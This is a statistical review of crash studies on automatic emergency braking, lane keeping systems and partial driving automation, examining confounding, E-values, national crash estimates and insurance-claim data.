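IIHS reports Cicchino's estimate that her results would match those of the Swedish and truck studies if drivers had always left LDW on. Assuming 51% of systems were on, constant use would raise her 21% reduction in injury crashes to 41%, fairly close to the 53% in the Swedish study. But her 11% reduction in all crashes would rise to 22%, less than half the 48% found for trucks. It would reach 48% only if about 23% of systems had been on, well below even the one-third found among Hondas.

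Disuse explains even less of the PARTS results. If LKA prevented half of road departures when on, as AEB does with rear-end striking crashes, the results would imply that only about 11% of drivers left it on. None of the surveys found a rate near that low. At the rates IIHS observed, drivers switching LKA off could reduce its measured effect by about half, but explaining the results this way would take a reduction of about nine-tenths.

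LKA could still be effective when a car drifts. If it was on in half of the cars and could have corrected only a third of road departures, a 5.3% reduction would mean that it prevented about 32% of the correctable departures in cars where it was on. Sternlund's finding that LDW could have helped in about a third of fatal crashes makes the one-third assumption conceivable, although the finding comes from another country and includes head-on crashes. Most plausibly, lane systems provide a moderate benefit in a minority of road departures, and drivers lost part of this benefit by switching them off. This explanation depends on the 5.3% reduction being real, which is in doubt given the size of the regression adjustment.

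If the effect was small largely because many drivers didn't use the systems, newer cars should show a larger effect. A rise in use from 51% to 87% would increase the measured effect by about 70%, for example from 4% to 7%. PARTS found no statistically significant change between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023, but its estimates for the separate periods were too imprecise to detect a gain of three percentage points.

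A more informative comparison would use car models in which the automaker changed the switch but not the lane system. If a manufacturer moved the control from a button to a menu, more drivers would leave the system on without having become more careful. If road departures then fell, with no similar fall in other crashes, that would be good evidence that using the system reduces road departures. Researchers would need several such car models, because the expected difference is only a few percent.

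## Checking whether other differences between cars and drivers explain the result

Cars with AEB or lane keeping assistance (LKA) may also have better headlights, cost more and belong to different kinds of people than cars without these systems. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have data on. To judge whether the others matter, they can check whether cars with a system also do better on roads or in types of crashes where it could not have helped. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, applied this check to partial driving automation, which combines lane centering with automatic control of speed and following distance. Nissans with the option had fewer crashes on freeways than similar Nissans without it, but the gap in rear-end crashes was even wider on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system.

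### Who buys the systems and what comes with them

The table lists the main rival explanations for a lower crash rate among equipped cars.

| Rival explanation | What researchers can adjust for | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| More careful people buy the option | Age, gender and, with insurance data, risk level | Following distance, tiredness, phone use |
| The option comes on expensive trim levels | Model and model year | Better tyres or brakes, the owner's income |
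| The same package includes better headlights or sensors | Features that the automaker lists by VIN | Quality of the basic headlights, range of the sensors |
| Owners drive in safer places or at safer times | State, and the conditions recorded for each crash | Share of miles on freeways, on rural roads or at night |

Age and gender are worth including because crash rates differ so much between groups. Among the Nissans, drivers under 25 struck the vehicle ahead on freeways 2.5 times as often per mile as drivers aged 25 to 64, and men did so 40% more often than women. But drivers of the same age and gender can follow other cars at very different distances, and PARTS acknowledged in January 2025 that age, gender and vehicle model might not fully capture how people drive.

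The risk level an insurer assigns comes closer to measuring a driver's own record, to the extent that the insurer bases it on past crashes and traffic tickets. Cicchino had this information for the GM cars. PARTS has no insurance data, and the 2024 study adjusted for age and gender but not for risk level. Adjusting for demographics lowered Cicchino's estimate for lane departure warning from 18% to 11%, so the recorded traits clearly matter.

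Fleet vehicles partly separate AEB's effect from buyers' preferences, because their drivers usually did not choose the equipment. Aukema and colleagues found that AEB reduced rear-end striking crashes by 43% in fleet vehicles and 50% in retail ones. If careful private buyers were the main reason for AEB's apparent effect, the fleet figure should be much lower than the retail one. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies that order AEB may also train their drivers better, and some former fleet cars had private owners by the time they crashed.

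Bundled equipment can make it impossible to isolate one system's effect. Cicchino had planned to test whether adaptive cruise control prevented rear-end crashes in BMWs, but the BMWs that had it also had better AEB. Their AEB used a camera as well as radar and worked at all speeds, while AEB on BMWs without adaptive cruise control used radar alone and on some models worked only up to 35 mph. Any difference in crashes could have come from the better AEB, so she dropped the analysis.

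Headlights cause a similar problem for lane systems, because cars run off the road more often in the dark. Nissan sold LKA on its 2018 and 2019 Rogues in a package that almost always included automatic high beams, so Cicchino could not separate their effects. She could do so for BMWs, and the cars with automatic high beams had 17% more lane departure crashes on freeways (4 to 31%) than the cars without them. Better lighting is unlikely to cause crashes, and another automaker's version appeared to prevent them. If the 17% increase comes from differences in owners or other equipment, then the effect of such differences can, even after adjustment, be three times as large as the 5.3% reduction that PARTS found for LKA.

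### Looking for an effect where the system cannot act

The logic of the check is simple if other differences between cars and drivers change crash rates by the same proportion everywhere:

measured rate ratio = ratio due to the system × ratio due to everything else

A system cannot affect crashes where it does not work, so any difference in crashes there must come from other differences between the cars or their drivers. Suppose that cars with a freeway-only system have 0.70 times as many crashes as other cars on freeways and 0.80 times as many on city streets. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 removes the effect of those other differences and gives 0.875, so the system prevented about 12% of freeway crashes, not the 30% suggested by the freeway ratio alone.

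Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works at nearly all speeds, so researchers cannot check it on roads where it would be inactive. They can instead look at crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind. In PARTS's mileage study, vehicles with AEB had 50% fewer crashes per mile in which they hit the vehicle ahead, but only 6% fewer in which they were hit from behind, so driving in safer places does not by itself explain the 50% reduction.

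Comparing struck crashes does not account for every difference between drivers. Someone who keeps a long distance from the car ahead will seldom hit it but can still be hit from behind. Crashes in which the driver ran a red light would be a better test of carelessness, because ordinary AEB probably does little to prevent them. PARTS still lists AEB for intersections among the emerging features it has yet to study. If cars with ordinary AEB also had far fewer red-light crashes, careful driving would probably account for part of the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes.

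Lane systems typically switch off at low speeds, so they should have less effect on slow roads if the estimated benefit is real. In PARTS's January 2025 study, LDW alone was less effective where the limit was under 25 mph, as expected, but the effect of LDW with LKA did not detectably change with the speed limit. In November, after adding seat belt use and the presence of occupants over 65 to the regression, PARTS detected no differences by speed limit for any lane system. Because the overall effect is about 5%, it would be hard to detect a difference even if the systems had no benefit on slow roads, so these results neither support nor undermine the estimate for LKA.

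### Nissan Rogues and BMWs with partial automation

In a 2024 study, Cicchino tested whether partial automation prevents crashes that AEB and LKA do not. Insurance claims for the same cars had shown little evidence that it does, but IIHS noted that claims for minor low-speed crashes could hide a benefit on fast roads. Using police reports, Cicchino could select the relevant crashes and roads.

The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. Nissan's system is called ProPILOT Assist and BMW's is Driving Assistant Plus. Both require the driver's hands on the wheel, and neither is limited to particular roads. The manufacturers supplied lists of which cars had which features. ProPILOT Assist was optional on the 2018 and 2019 Rogues, all of which had automatic emergency braking.

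The crash reports came from 17 states and covered 2013 to 2022, with some years missing in some states. Where a report gave coordinates, Cicchino used them to match the crash to a road within 18 metres on a federal map. For the others she relied on the state's own description of the road. She then counted two types of crash on freeways, a category that included interstates and other limited-access roads:

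- rear-end crashes in which the study car struck the vehicle ahead
- lane departures, meaning single-vehicle crashes and sideswipes between cars going the same way

She left out cars that were changing lanes, merging, passing or turning before a lane departure crash, because those drivers probably meant to leave their lane. She also left out head-on crashes, because median barriers should prevent them on freeways.

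To estimate how many miles insured cars were driven, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) took odometer readings from the vehicle history company CARFAX. A car that went from 20,000 to 26,000 miles in 200 days, for example, averaged 30 miles a day. HLDI averaged the daily mileage of similar cars with similar drivers, then multiplied that average by the total number of days all such cars were insured. The estimate does not show which roads people drove on.

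Cicchino analysed the crashes with negative binomial regression. It resembles the Poisson regression in her earlier studies, with the logarithm of miles as the offset, but allows crash counts to scatter more widely. In a Poisson model the variance of a count equals its expected value. A negative binomial model adds a term, estimated from the data:

variance = expected crashes + a × (expected crashes)²

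If a is 0, the model is a Poisson model. A larger a gives wider confidence intervals. The regression adjusted for state or region, model year, and the rated driver's age group and gender. For BMWs, it also adjusted for vehicle model, automatic high beams, and headlights that turn with the steering.

AEB was about as effective on the Rogues as in other studies. Rogues with FCW and AEB struck the vehicle ahead on freeways 49% less often per mile than Rogues without them. The next table compares Rogues that had partial automation with those that had only the relevant crash avoidance systems (FCW and AEB for rear-end crashes, LDW and LKA for lane departures). Slow roads have speed limits of 35 mph or less, and "dark" includes dawn and dusk.

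| Crashes | Crash avoidance only | With partial automation | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end striking, freeways | 422 | 73 | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Rear-end striking, slow roads | 432 | 54 | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Lane departure, freeways | 204 | 69 | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) |
| Lane departure, slow roads | 211 | 64 | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| Lane departure, freeways, dark | 81 | 21 | 0.57 (0.35 to 0.94) |
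| Lane departure, freeways, daylight | 123 | 48 | About 0.88, unadjusted |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had a quarter fewer crashes on freeways than Rogues with only AEB and LKA, but the system may not be the reason. If it were, the gap should shrink or disappear on slow roads. Instead, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer rear-end striking crashes and 31% fewer lane departures there. Something else about these cars or their owners must have lowered their crash rate on slow roads, and could have done the same on freeways.

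BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departures on freeways than BMWs with LKA alone, but the interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, so the data show no clear difference. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and concluded that people should think of it as "a convenience feature, and not a safety feature" until there is strong evidence that it does.

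Drivers' limited use of similar systems is another reason to doubt the freeway result. In a field test that Cicchino cites, drivers of Volvos with a similar system used it for 8 to 20% of their freeway miles on average, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT Assist for 20% of their freeway miles, and those miles were as risky as the rest, even a system that prevented every crash while in use would reduce freeway crashes by only 20%, less than the estimated 26% reduction in rear-end crashes. Nobody measured use among the Rogue owners, who may have used the system more. If they used it for half of their freeway miles, it would have to prevent 52% of the remaining rear-end crashes on those miles to produce the estimated reduction, or 26% if they used it for every freeway mile.

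### How far to trust the slow-road check

ProPILOT Assist can work on slow roads. Its adaptive cruise control operates at low speeds, and its lane centering needs a speed of at least about 37 mph unless the car is following another. A driver about to hit the car ahead is following it, so the system could in principle have prevented some of these rear-end crashes.

Adaptive cruise control is unlikely to explain the difference. On slow roads, Rogues with adaptive cruise control but no lane centering had 12.1 rear-end striking crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as the 12.0 for Rogues with only FCW and AEB. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 6.6. If cruise control had prevented the crashes, both groups that had it should have had lower rates. ProPILOT Assist also includes lane centering, but that has no obvious way of keeping a car from hitting the one ahead.

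The mileage data are a more serious weakness. Cicchino divided freeway crashes by each group's total miles, and did the same for crashes on slow roads. If the groups split their driving differently, the error is:

measured ratio on a road type = true ratio × (share of miles there, cars with automation ÷ share of miles there, other cars)

People who drive a lot on freeways have more reason to pay for partial automation. Suppose that its owners do 36% of their driving on freeways and 34% on slow roads, while other owners do 30% on freeways and 40% on slow roads. Even if both groups crash equally often per mile on every road, the measured ratios will be:

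freeways: 36 ÷ 30 = 1.20

slow roads: 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85

Cars with automation would appear to crash 20% more often on freeways and 15% less often on slow roads. The study would therefore underestimate the benefit on freeways and overestimate it on slow roads, so these cars could show a lower crash rate on slow roads even if their owners were no more careful than other drivers. (Cicchino's paper says the study would underestimate the effect on both types of road, which is probably a mistake.) If automation owners instead did less of their driving on freeways, both errors would reverse.

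In this example, correcting the rear-end results changes the freeway ratio from 0.74 to 0.62 and the slow-road ratio from 0.57 to 0.67. This makes the benefit slightly larger on freeways, as expected if automation works, but a 33% gap on slow roads remains unexplained.

Uneven mileage would explain the whole slow-road gap only if automation owners did just 23% of their driving on slow roads, compared with 40% for other owners. If they drove the difference on freeways, the corrected freeway ratio would be 0.47, and automation would have to prevent more than half of the remaining freeway crashes. It could do that only if drivers used it for most of their freeway miles. Uneven mileage can therefore explain part of the slow-road gap, but probably not all of it.

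The comparison between daylight and darkness has the same flaw, because Cicchino did not know how many miles people drove at night. She suggests that better headlights may have contributed to the large gap in the dark. IIHS rated the headlights on Rogues from these years either poor or acceptable, and the data did not show which car had which. But the same pattern would appear if owners of the equipped cars drove less at night. Chance could also explain it. A rough calculation from the crash counts gives an interval of about 0.4 to 1.2 for the night-time ratio divided by the daytime ratio, which includes 1, or no difference. Headlights are also a poor explanation for the rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has lit tail lights.

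The other comparisons are also imprecise because they involve few crashes. The 0.57 for rear-end crashes on slow roads is based on 54 crashes of cars with automation. The simple version of the check divides the freeway ratio by the slow-road ratio, which gives 1.30 for rear-end crashes. Taken literally, this means that ProPILOT Assist increased rear-end crashes on freeways by 30%, but the approximate 95% interval runs from a 17% reduction to a doubling. For lane departures the result is 1.09, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.65. The freeway results are therefore not good evidence that ProPILOT Assist reduces crashes, though the system may still reduce them.

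Both systems were also early designs, and Cicchino notes that they do not represent what Nissan and BMW sell now. A better study would record where each car was driven and when its system was on.

### A stricter check with Super Cruise

GM's Super Cruise steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel and uses a camera to monitor whether the driver is watching the road. It allows a cleaner test because drivers can switch it on only on roads GM has mapped for it, mainly freeways, so it cannot have been on during a crash on any other road.

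In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) compared Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise. To separate its effect from that of the equipment bundled with it, they chose comparison cars that also had AEB using both radar and a camera, LKA, and lane change warnings. Their data, from 12 states, included 2,351 crashes with known locations. Of these, 276 were relevant to the analysis and happened on roads where Super Cruise can be used, and only 18 of those involved a car with the system.

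The researchers used quasi-induced exposure for their main regression. With struck crashes on the same roads as the control, cars with Super Cruise had 85% higher odds of a sideswipe (odds ratio 1.85, interval 0.63 to 5.44). With sideswipes on other roads as the control, the odds ratio fell to 1.07 (0.45 to 2.58). Cars with Super Cruise seemed to have more sideswipes everywhere, so the system was probably not the cause. The check counted against an apparent harm here, rather than an apparent benefit as with the Rogues.

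For rear-end striking crashes, the odds ratio was close to 0.6 with each control, but it depends on only two crashes of equipped cars, and the intervals run from about 0.1 to about 3. A more precise estimate of this size would be better evidence for Super Cruise than the Rogue results are for ProPILOT Assist, because the gap appeared only where the system could work.

Unlike most crash studies, Leslie and colleagues' study had data on whether the system was on around the time of a crash. GM could determine this for Super Cruise in eight relevant crashes, using data transmitted by the cars. Super Cruise was on shortly before one of them, a rear-end crash, but its role is unclear. Drivers used it for about 18% of their driving on compatible roads, so if it made no difference, we would expect it to be on in one or two of the eight crashes. Even if it had been on in none of them, that would have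 been weak evidence of a benefit, because it would happen by chance 20% of the time (0.82⁸ = 0.20).

The study found no statistically significant effect in any of its tests, but it included too few crashes to detect anything but a very large effect. If Super Cruise prevents 20% of relevant crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 20% of their miles on those roads, equipped cars would have only 4% fewer crashes. Leslie and colleagues calculated that they would need 14,542 relevant crashes for an 80% chance of detecting that difference if a quarter of the cars were equipped. The largest group they tested had 73. GM also paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, so a larger independent study would be valuable.

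### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

No check can rule out every difference between equipped and unequipped cars, but researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to produce the whole result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a measure of this, the E-value, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*.

A hidden factor, such as a habit of following too closely, can bias a comparison only if it affects the crash rate and is more common in one group than in the other. Let R be the number of times by which the factor multiplies the crash rate, and D the number of times by which it is more common among drivers of unequipped cars. The most that it can change the measured rate ratio is:

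bias factor = (R × D) ÷ (R + D − 1)

If tailgating quadruples the rate of striking crashes and is twice as common among drivers without AEB, the bias factor is (4 × 2) ÷ (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. PARTS estimates a rate ratio of 0.509 for AEB, so the true ratio could be as high as 0.509 × 1.6 = 0.81. AEB would then still reduce striking crashes by at least 19%.

The E-value is the strength that R and D would both need for the bias factor to account for the whole result. For a rate ratio below 1, the calculation starts by inverting it. For AEB:

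1 ÷ 0.509 = 1.96

E-value = 1.96 + √(1.96 × 0.96) = 3.3

For LKA, with a rate ratio of 0.947:

1 ÷ 0.947 = 1.056

E-value = 1.056 + √(1.056 × 0.056) = 1.3

The last column of the next table applies the same formula to the end of the 95% interval closest to no effect.

| Estimate | Reduction | E-value | E-value for the weaker end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, all rear-end striking crashes (PARTS) | 49.1% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
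| FCW alone (Aukema and colleagues) | 16% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| LKA, moderate or worse injury (PARTS) | 9.2% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| LKA, all road departures (PARTS) | 5.3% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With quasi-induced exposure, the odds ratio estimates a rate ratio however common striking crashes are in the data. The different formula that VanderWeele and Ding recommend for odds ratios when the outcome is common therefore doesn't apply, even though more than a third of the records in the AEB analysis are striking crashes. That formula would give about 2.1 for AEB. The method also means that the hidden factor must raise striking crashes relative to struck ones.

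A factor as strong as the E-value of 3.3 would explain the result only in the worst case. For tailgating, that means every driver without AEB tailgates, only 30% of those with AEB do, and tailgating multiplies striking crashes by 3.3. AEB would then appear to reduce these crashes by 49% even if it did nothing. If 33% of drivers without AEB and 10% of those with it tailgate, tailgating is still 3.3 times as common without AEB, but the apparent reduction is only about 30%. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows that the bounds behind the E-value are not always sharp, meaning that in some data no factor of the stated strength could produce that much bias.

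The hidden factor's R and D need not be equal, since a larger R can make up for a smaller D. VanderWeele and Ding suggest comparing the result with factors that researchers have measured. Among the Rogues, being under 25 multiplied the rate of rear-end striking crashes by about 2.5. To explain AEB's effect, a hidden factor that raised the rate as much would have to be at least 5.7 times as common among drivers of unequipped cars as among drivers of equipped ones, even after PARTS adjusted for age and gender. A factor that less than doubled the rate could not explain the effect, however unevenly it was distributed between the two groups.

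The LKA result is far more vulnerable to hidden differences between drivers. Male Rogue drivers had 1.5 times the lane departure rate of female drivers, and a hidden factor with an equally large effect could explain the 5.3% reduction if it were 19% more common among drivers of unequipped cars. In a more realistic example, suppose that 26% of drivers without LKA often drive while tired, compared with 20% of those with it, and that this doubles their rate of road departures. Cars with LKA would then have 4.8% fewer road departures even if the system did nothing. A six-point difference in tired driving between the buyers of different cars would not be surprising.

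A low E-value is not evidence that a system has no effect. If LKA prevents 5% of road departures, even a perfect study would give it an E-value of 1.3. More data would narrow the confidence interval without raising the E-value much. A hidden factor can also make the estimated benefit too small. This could happen, for example, if people who know that they drift out of their lane are more likely to buy LKA.

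The E-value addresses hidden differences between drivers, but not other problems that could change the result, such as a type of control crash that is a poor comparison for road departures, wrong equipment records or a mistaken correction for newer model years. VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for a good E-value, because its meaning depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for and how strong the remaining factors are likely to be.

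The Rogue data give one estimate of how strong those factors can be. If ProPILOT Assist had no effect on slow roads, other differences reduced rear-end crashes there by 43%, even after adjustment for age and gender. That is a bias factor of 1 ÷ 0.57 = 1.75. A bias that large would shrink AEB's 49% reduction to 11%, and a bias of 1.96 would account for all of it.

That is a reason to take confounding seriously even for AEB, but the comparison probably overstates the problem. The upper end of the Rogue interval, 0.80, implies a bias factor of 1.25, which would still leave AEB with a 36% reduction. Part of the slow-road gap may also come from the undivided mileage, an error that quasi-induced exposure largely avoids for rear-end crashes. Few Rogue buyers chose the optional ProPILOT Assist, whereas AEB spread from 4% of new cars to 94%. If most of AEB's apparent effect had come from its early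 buyers being more cautious, the estimated effect should have shrunk as ordinary buyers got it too, but it grew slightly. For LKA, however, a bias factor of just 1.06 would remove the entire 5.3% reduction.

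## From one type of crash to all crashes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. But most police-reported crashes are of other kinds, and AEB prevents few of them. If every car had AEB, the total number of crashes would fall by roughly a sixth. If every car had a lane system, the total would fall by about 1%.

### The share of crashes a system can affect

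The conversion takes one multiplication:

reduction in all crashes = share of crashes that are relevant × reduction in relevant crashes

Rear-end crashes made up about a third of US police-reported crashes in 2016, according to Cicchino's study of GM cars. With the 49% reduction that PARTS found, the result is:

0.33 × 0.49 = 0.16, or 16% fewer crashes

In 2017, IIHS estimated that lane departure warning (LDW) on all passenger vehicles would have prevented nearly 85,000 crashes in 2015. The estimate was based on Cicchino's finding of an 11% reduction in single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes. Dividing 85,000 by 0.11 gives about 770,000 relevant crashes that year.

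The total for all crashes is less certain. IIHS's figures imply about 5.4 million police-reported crashes in 2013, and Cicchino's imply about 7.2 million in 2016. These totals are estimates from samples of police reports, and NHTSA introduced a new sample in 2016, which probably explains much of the increase. The 770,000 crashes were therefore between 11% and 14% of the total.

| System | Relevant share of all crashes | Reduction in relevant crashes | Reduction in all crashes |
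|---|---|---|---|
| FCW with AEB (PARTS) | 33% | 49% | 16% |
| FCW alone (Aukema and colleagues) | 33% | 16% | 5% |
| LDW (Cicchino) | 11 to 14% | 11% | 1.2 to 1.6% |
| LDW and LKA (PARTS) | 11 to 14% | 5.3% | 0.6 to 0.8% |

The last row assumes that the 5.3% reduction, which PARTS measured only for single-vehicle road departures, also applies to sideswipes and head-on crashes.

One driver who buys a car with AEB gets a smaller reduction than 16%. The cars in Cicchino's GM study were in 40,800 crashes of all kinds, and they struck the vehicle ahead in only 10% of them. That share would have been about 12% if none of the cars had FCW or AEB. AEB cut those crashes by 43%, which lowers a car's total crashes by about 5%. The driver gets the rest of the 16% only when the cars behind have AEB too.

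### The published national totals

In 2016, IIHS estimated that AEB on every vehicle would have prevented at least 700,000 crashes in 2013, or 13% of all police-reported crashes. The estimate used the 39% reduction from the early version of Cicchino's results. Dividing 13% by 39% gives one third as the share of crashes that are of the relevant type, which matches the share Cicchino reported for 2016.

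The final version of Cicchino's study, published in 2017, raised the total to almost 1 million crashes and more than 400,000 injuries in 2014. Most of the increase comes from raising the effectiveness estimate from 39% to 50%, which changes 700,000 crashes to about 900,000. The change of year and rounding could account for the rest. The total is therefore only as precise as the effectiveness estimate. The GM study's confidence interval of 25% to 57% would correspond to between 0.5 and 1.1 million crashes.

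IIHS estimated that LDW could have prevented more than 55,000 injuries in 2015, in addition to the 85,000 crashes. This injury estimate is weaker than the one for AEB because it relies on the 21% reduction in injury crashes, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The data are therefore also compatible with LDW preventing no injuries.

The PARTS results would give a much lower estimate of the crashes that lane systems could prevent. If lane keeping assistance (LKA) prevented 5.3% of the 770,000 relevant crashes, that would be about 41,000 crashes. LDW alone would prevent about 15,000, based on the 2% reduction that PARTS estimated.

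However, the estimate of 85,000 may be too low in one respect. Some of the crashes counted in the 11% figure began when the other car drifted. If every car had LDW, that car would have it too, which might prevent some of these crashes.

### What the totals assume

Cicchino calculated her total for 2014 as if every vehicle had FCW and AEB that performed like the systems she studied. Those systems were options on fairly new Acuras, Mercedes-Benzes, Subarus and Volvos. Most cars on the road in 2014 were older, many were cheaper, and their drivers may have differed in ways that affect how much AEB helps.

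PARTS has since found nearly the same reduction across 168 models from nine automakers, so the result does not depend on those four brands. It is harder to know whether the result holds for older cars, because no PARTS car was more than about eight years old when it crashed, and AEB can stop a car only as quickly as its tyres and brakes allow. Owners rarely add AEB to an old car, so every car will have it only once today's new cars are old. Applying the result to that future fleet assumes that AEB still works as well in a 15-year-old car with its third owner, and nobody has had the data to test that.

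The total is moderately sensitive to this. Suppose that drivers like those in the studies account for a third of rear-end crashes and AEB prevents 50% of theirs, but it prevents only 35% of everyone else's:

(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 35%) = 40%

All crashes would then fall by about 13% instead of 17%, and the total for 2014 would be closer to 800,000 than 1 million. The estimate could also be too low. PARTS found that AEB was most effective for drivers under 25, so if younger people tend to drive older cars, the average effect across the country could be larger than in the studies.

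The totals also count the whole measured reduction as an effect of the system. Any part of it that came from equipped cars having more careful owners would not carry over to other drivers, which matters much more for the lane-keeping total than for the AEB total. The AEB total also depends on automatic braking not causing equipped cars to be hit from behind more often, and PARTS's mileage data showed no sign that it does.

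Some of the predicted benefit has already arrived. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a presentation by the chief insurance operations officer of IIHS and HLDI, used a figure of 32.4% for the share of vehicles with front AEB. The formula then needs a third factor:

share relevant × effectiveness × share of cars equipped = 0.33 × 0.50 × 0.324 = 5%

This assumes that cars with and without AEB would otherwise have equally many rear-end crashes. For every 100 crashes that would happen without AEB, about 95 would happen now, and 83 if every car had it. Equipping the remaining cars would therefore prevent about 12% of current crashes, not 17%. Rear-end crashes also become a smaller share of all crashes as AEB spreads, falling here from 33% to just under 30%, so using the 2016 share probably overstates how many more crashes AEB can prevent.

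### What insurance claims show

Insurers pay claims for many crashes that police never record. HLDI counts claims per insured vehicle year and uses Poisson regression with much the same control variables as Cicchino. Property damage liability insurance pays for damage that an at-fault driver does to other people's vehicles and property. Collision insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own car.

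HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compares four packages, each with more functions than the one before. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) does the same for six bundles. The table shows the difference in property damage liability claims between cars with and without the systems. The Nissan figure comes from an HLDI study that Cicchino summarizes.

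| Cars | Systems | Property damage liability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | FCW and AEB | 8% fewer |
| BMW and Mini | FCW and LDW | 3% more, not statistically significant |
| BMW and Mini | The same with AEB | 13% fewer |
| BMW and Mini | The same with adaptive cruise control | 25% fewer |
| BMW and Mini | The same with lane centering and front cross-traffic alert | 25% fewer |
| Mazda | FCW and AEB | 13% fewer |
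| Mazda | The fullest bundle, with rear AEB | 39% fewer |

Collision claims changed less. They fell by 7% for BMWs with AEB and by 2.6% for Mazdas with FCW and AEB, but stayed about the same for the Rogues.

HLDI's most recent figures are for bundles of driver-assistance features. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) reports that cars from model years 2017 to 2022 with a bundle had almost 40% fewer property damage liability claims and about 10% fewer collision claims than otherwise identical cars without one. All the bundles included FCW, AEB and LDW, and some also had parking and reversing systems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of braking or lane keeping.

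### Why claims fall less than rear-end crashes

HLDI's data do not record what kind of crash led to a claim, so an analyst has to count all claims, including those for parking-lot scrapes and reversing collisions. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), most insurance claims are for low-speed incidents in parking lots. FCW and front AEB do not help when a driver backs into a parked car.

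Moore gives a share that makes a rough comparison possible. In HLDI's data on the points of impact of striking and struck vehicles, front-to-rear crashes made up 41% of the damage estimates. If AEB prevented half of them, claims should fall by about 20%:

0.41 × 0.49 = 0.20

The measured reductions with AEB alone were 8% to 13%. Taken at face value, the insurance claims imply that AEB prevented 20% to 32% of front-to-rear crashes. Mixing crash types therefore accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the gap between the claims and police data.

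Several things could explain the rest. The 41% covers only crashes between two vehicles, but property damage liability insurance also pays for damage to things like fences, so the share of relevant claims is probably lower. Many front-to-rear claims are also for bumps at walking pace, a speed at which some early systems did not brake. And a crash that AEB makes too mild for a police report can still lead to a claim.

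Few people get hurt in car parks, so if parking damage dilutes the effect, injury claims should fall by more than damage claims. Bodily injury liability claims pay for injuries to people outside the policyholder's car. For BMWs with AEB, these claims fell by 19%, more than damage claims did. For Mazdas with FCW and AEB, they fell by 9%, less than the 13% fall in property damage claims, so this partial check gives no clear answer.

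The 39% and 40% reductions are too large for front AEB alone to explain. Preventing every front-to-rear crash would cut claims by only about 41%, and AEB prevents roughly half of those crashes. At least half of each reduction must therefore come from other features or from differences between the cars and their owners. The newest Mazdas had rear AEB, which brakes when the car is reversing at about 2 to 4 mph, and IIHS credits it with a noticeable part of the reduction. But these cars accounted for only 2% of the insured time in the study, and they also had a more advanced front AEB.

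The average claim became more expensive as claims became rarer. Moore reports that property damage liability claims cost about 15% more for cars with the bundle, although the damage is to somebody else's car and so has nothing to do with the price of the equipped car's sensors. His explanation is that the systems mostly remove cheap, low-speed crashes. In an invented example, 100 claims consist of 70 for $2,000 and 30 for $8,000, and the systems prevent 35 of the cheap ones and 6 of the expensive ones:

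| | Claims | Total cost | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the systems | 100 | $380,000 | $3,800 |
| With the systems | 59 | $262,000 | $4,441 |

The number of claims falls by 41%, the average claim rises by 17% and the total cost falls by 31%. Moore puts the fall in the total at almost 30%. Insurers care most about the total cost, but for safety researchers the 41% does not measure the fall in dangerous crashes, because so many of the missing claims were for minor damage.

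Insurance claims are even less useful for judging lane systems. A car that leaves the road usually damages itself, so the cost falls mainly under collision insurance, which also covers parking scrapes. If road departures were 10% of collision claims and LKA prevented 5% of those departures, collision claims would fall by 0.5%, too little for HLDI to detect for a single brand. The BMWs with only FCW and LDW had 1% more collision claims than cars with neither, but that difference could easily be due to chance and doesn't show whether the lane system is useful.

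### The limit for partial automation

Drivers mostly use partial automation on interstates and other freeways, which are among the safest roads. According to Cicchino, interstates accounted for 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes, so a crash was about a third as likely per mile on an interstate as on other roads. Rear-end crashes happen mainly on slower roads. According to Moore, 59% of them occur on roads with speed limits of 30 to 45 mph.

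The system could prevent only some types of interstate crash. Cicchino found that rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6% of all police-reported crashes in 2021. Moore gives the same share for 2022, along with 7% of deaths. Those percentages are the most that a system limited to interstates could prevent, even if it were always on there and never failed.

Drivers do not leave it on all the time. If they used it for half of their interstate driving, the limit would fall to 3%. Actual use may be lower still. In a study of GM cars with Super Cruise that Cicchino cites, drivers who used the system had it on for 40% of their miles on compatible roads, on average, but 28% of the equipped cars never used it at all. Together these give about 29%, if both groups drove equally far, and a limit of:

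0.06 × 0.29 = 1.7% of all crashes

Drivers also use such systems less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so the systems are probably on for a smaller share of risky miles than of all miles.

AEB and LKA already prevent some of the crashes that partial automation could prevent. If all of the 6% were rear-end crashes, AEB would leave about half of them, and partial automation in use half the time could prevent at most 1.5% of the original total. If all were lane departures, LKA would leave about 95% of them, and the limit would be 2.8%. The 6% includes both types, so the real limit is between these two figures, and reaching it would take a perfect system. A system that was on for half of interstate miles and prevented a quarter of the relevant crashes while on would lower the total by less than 1%.

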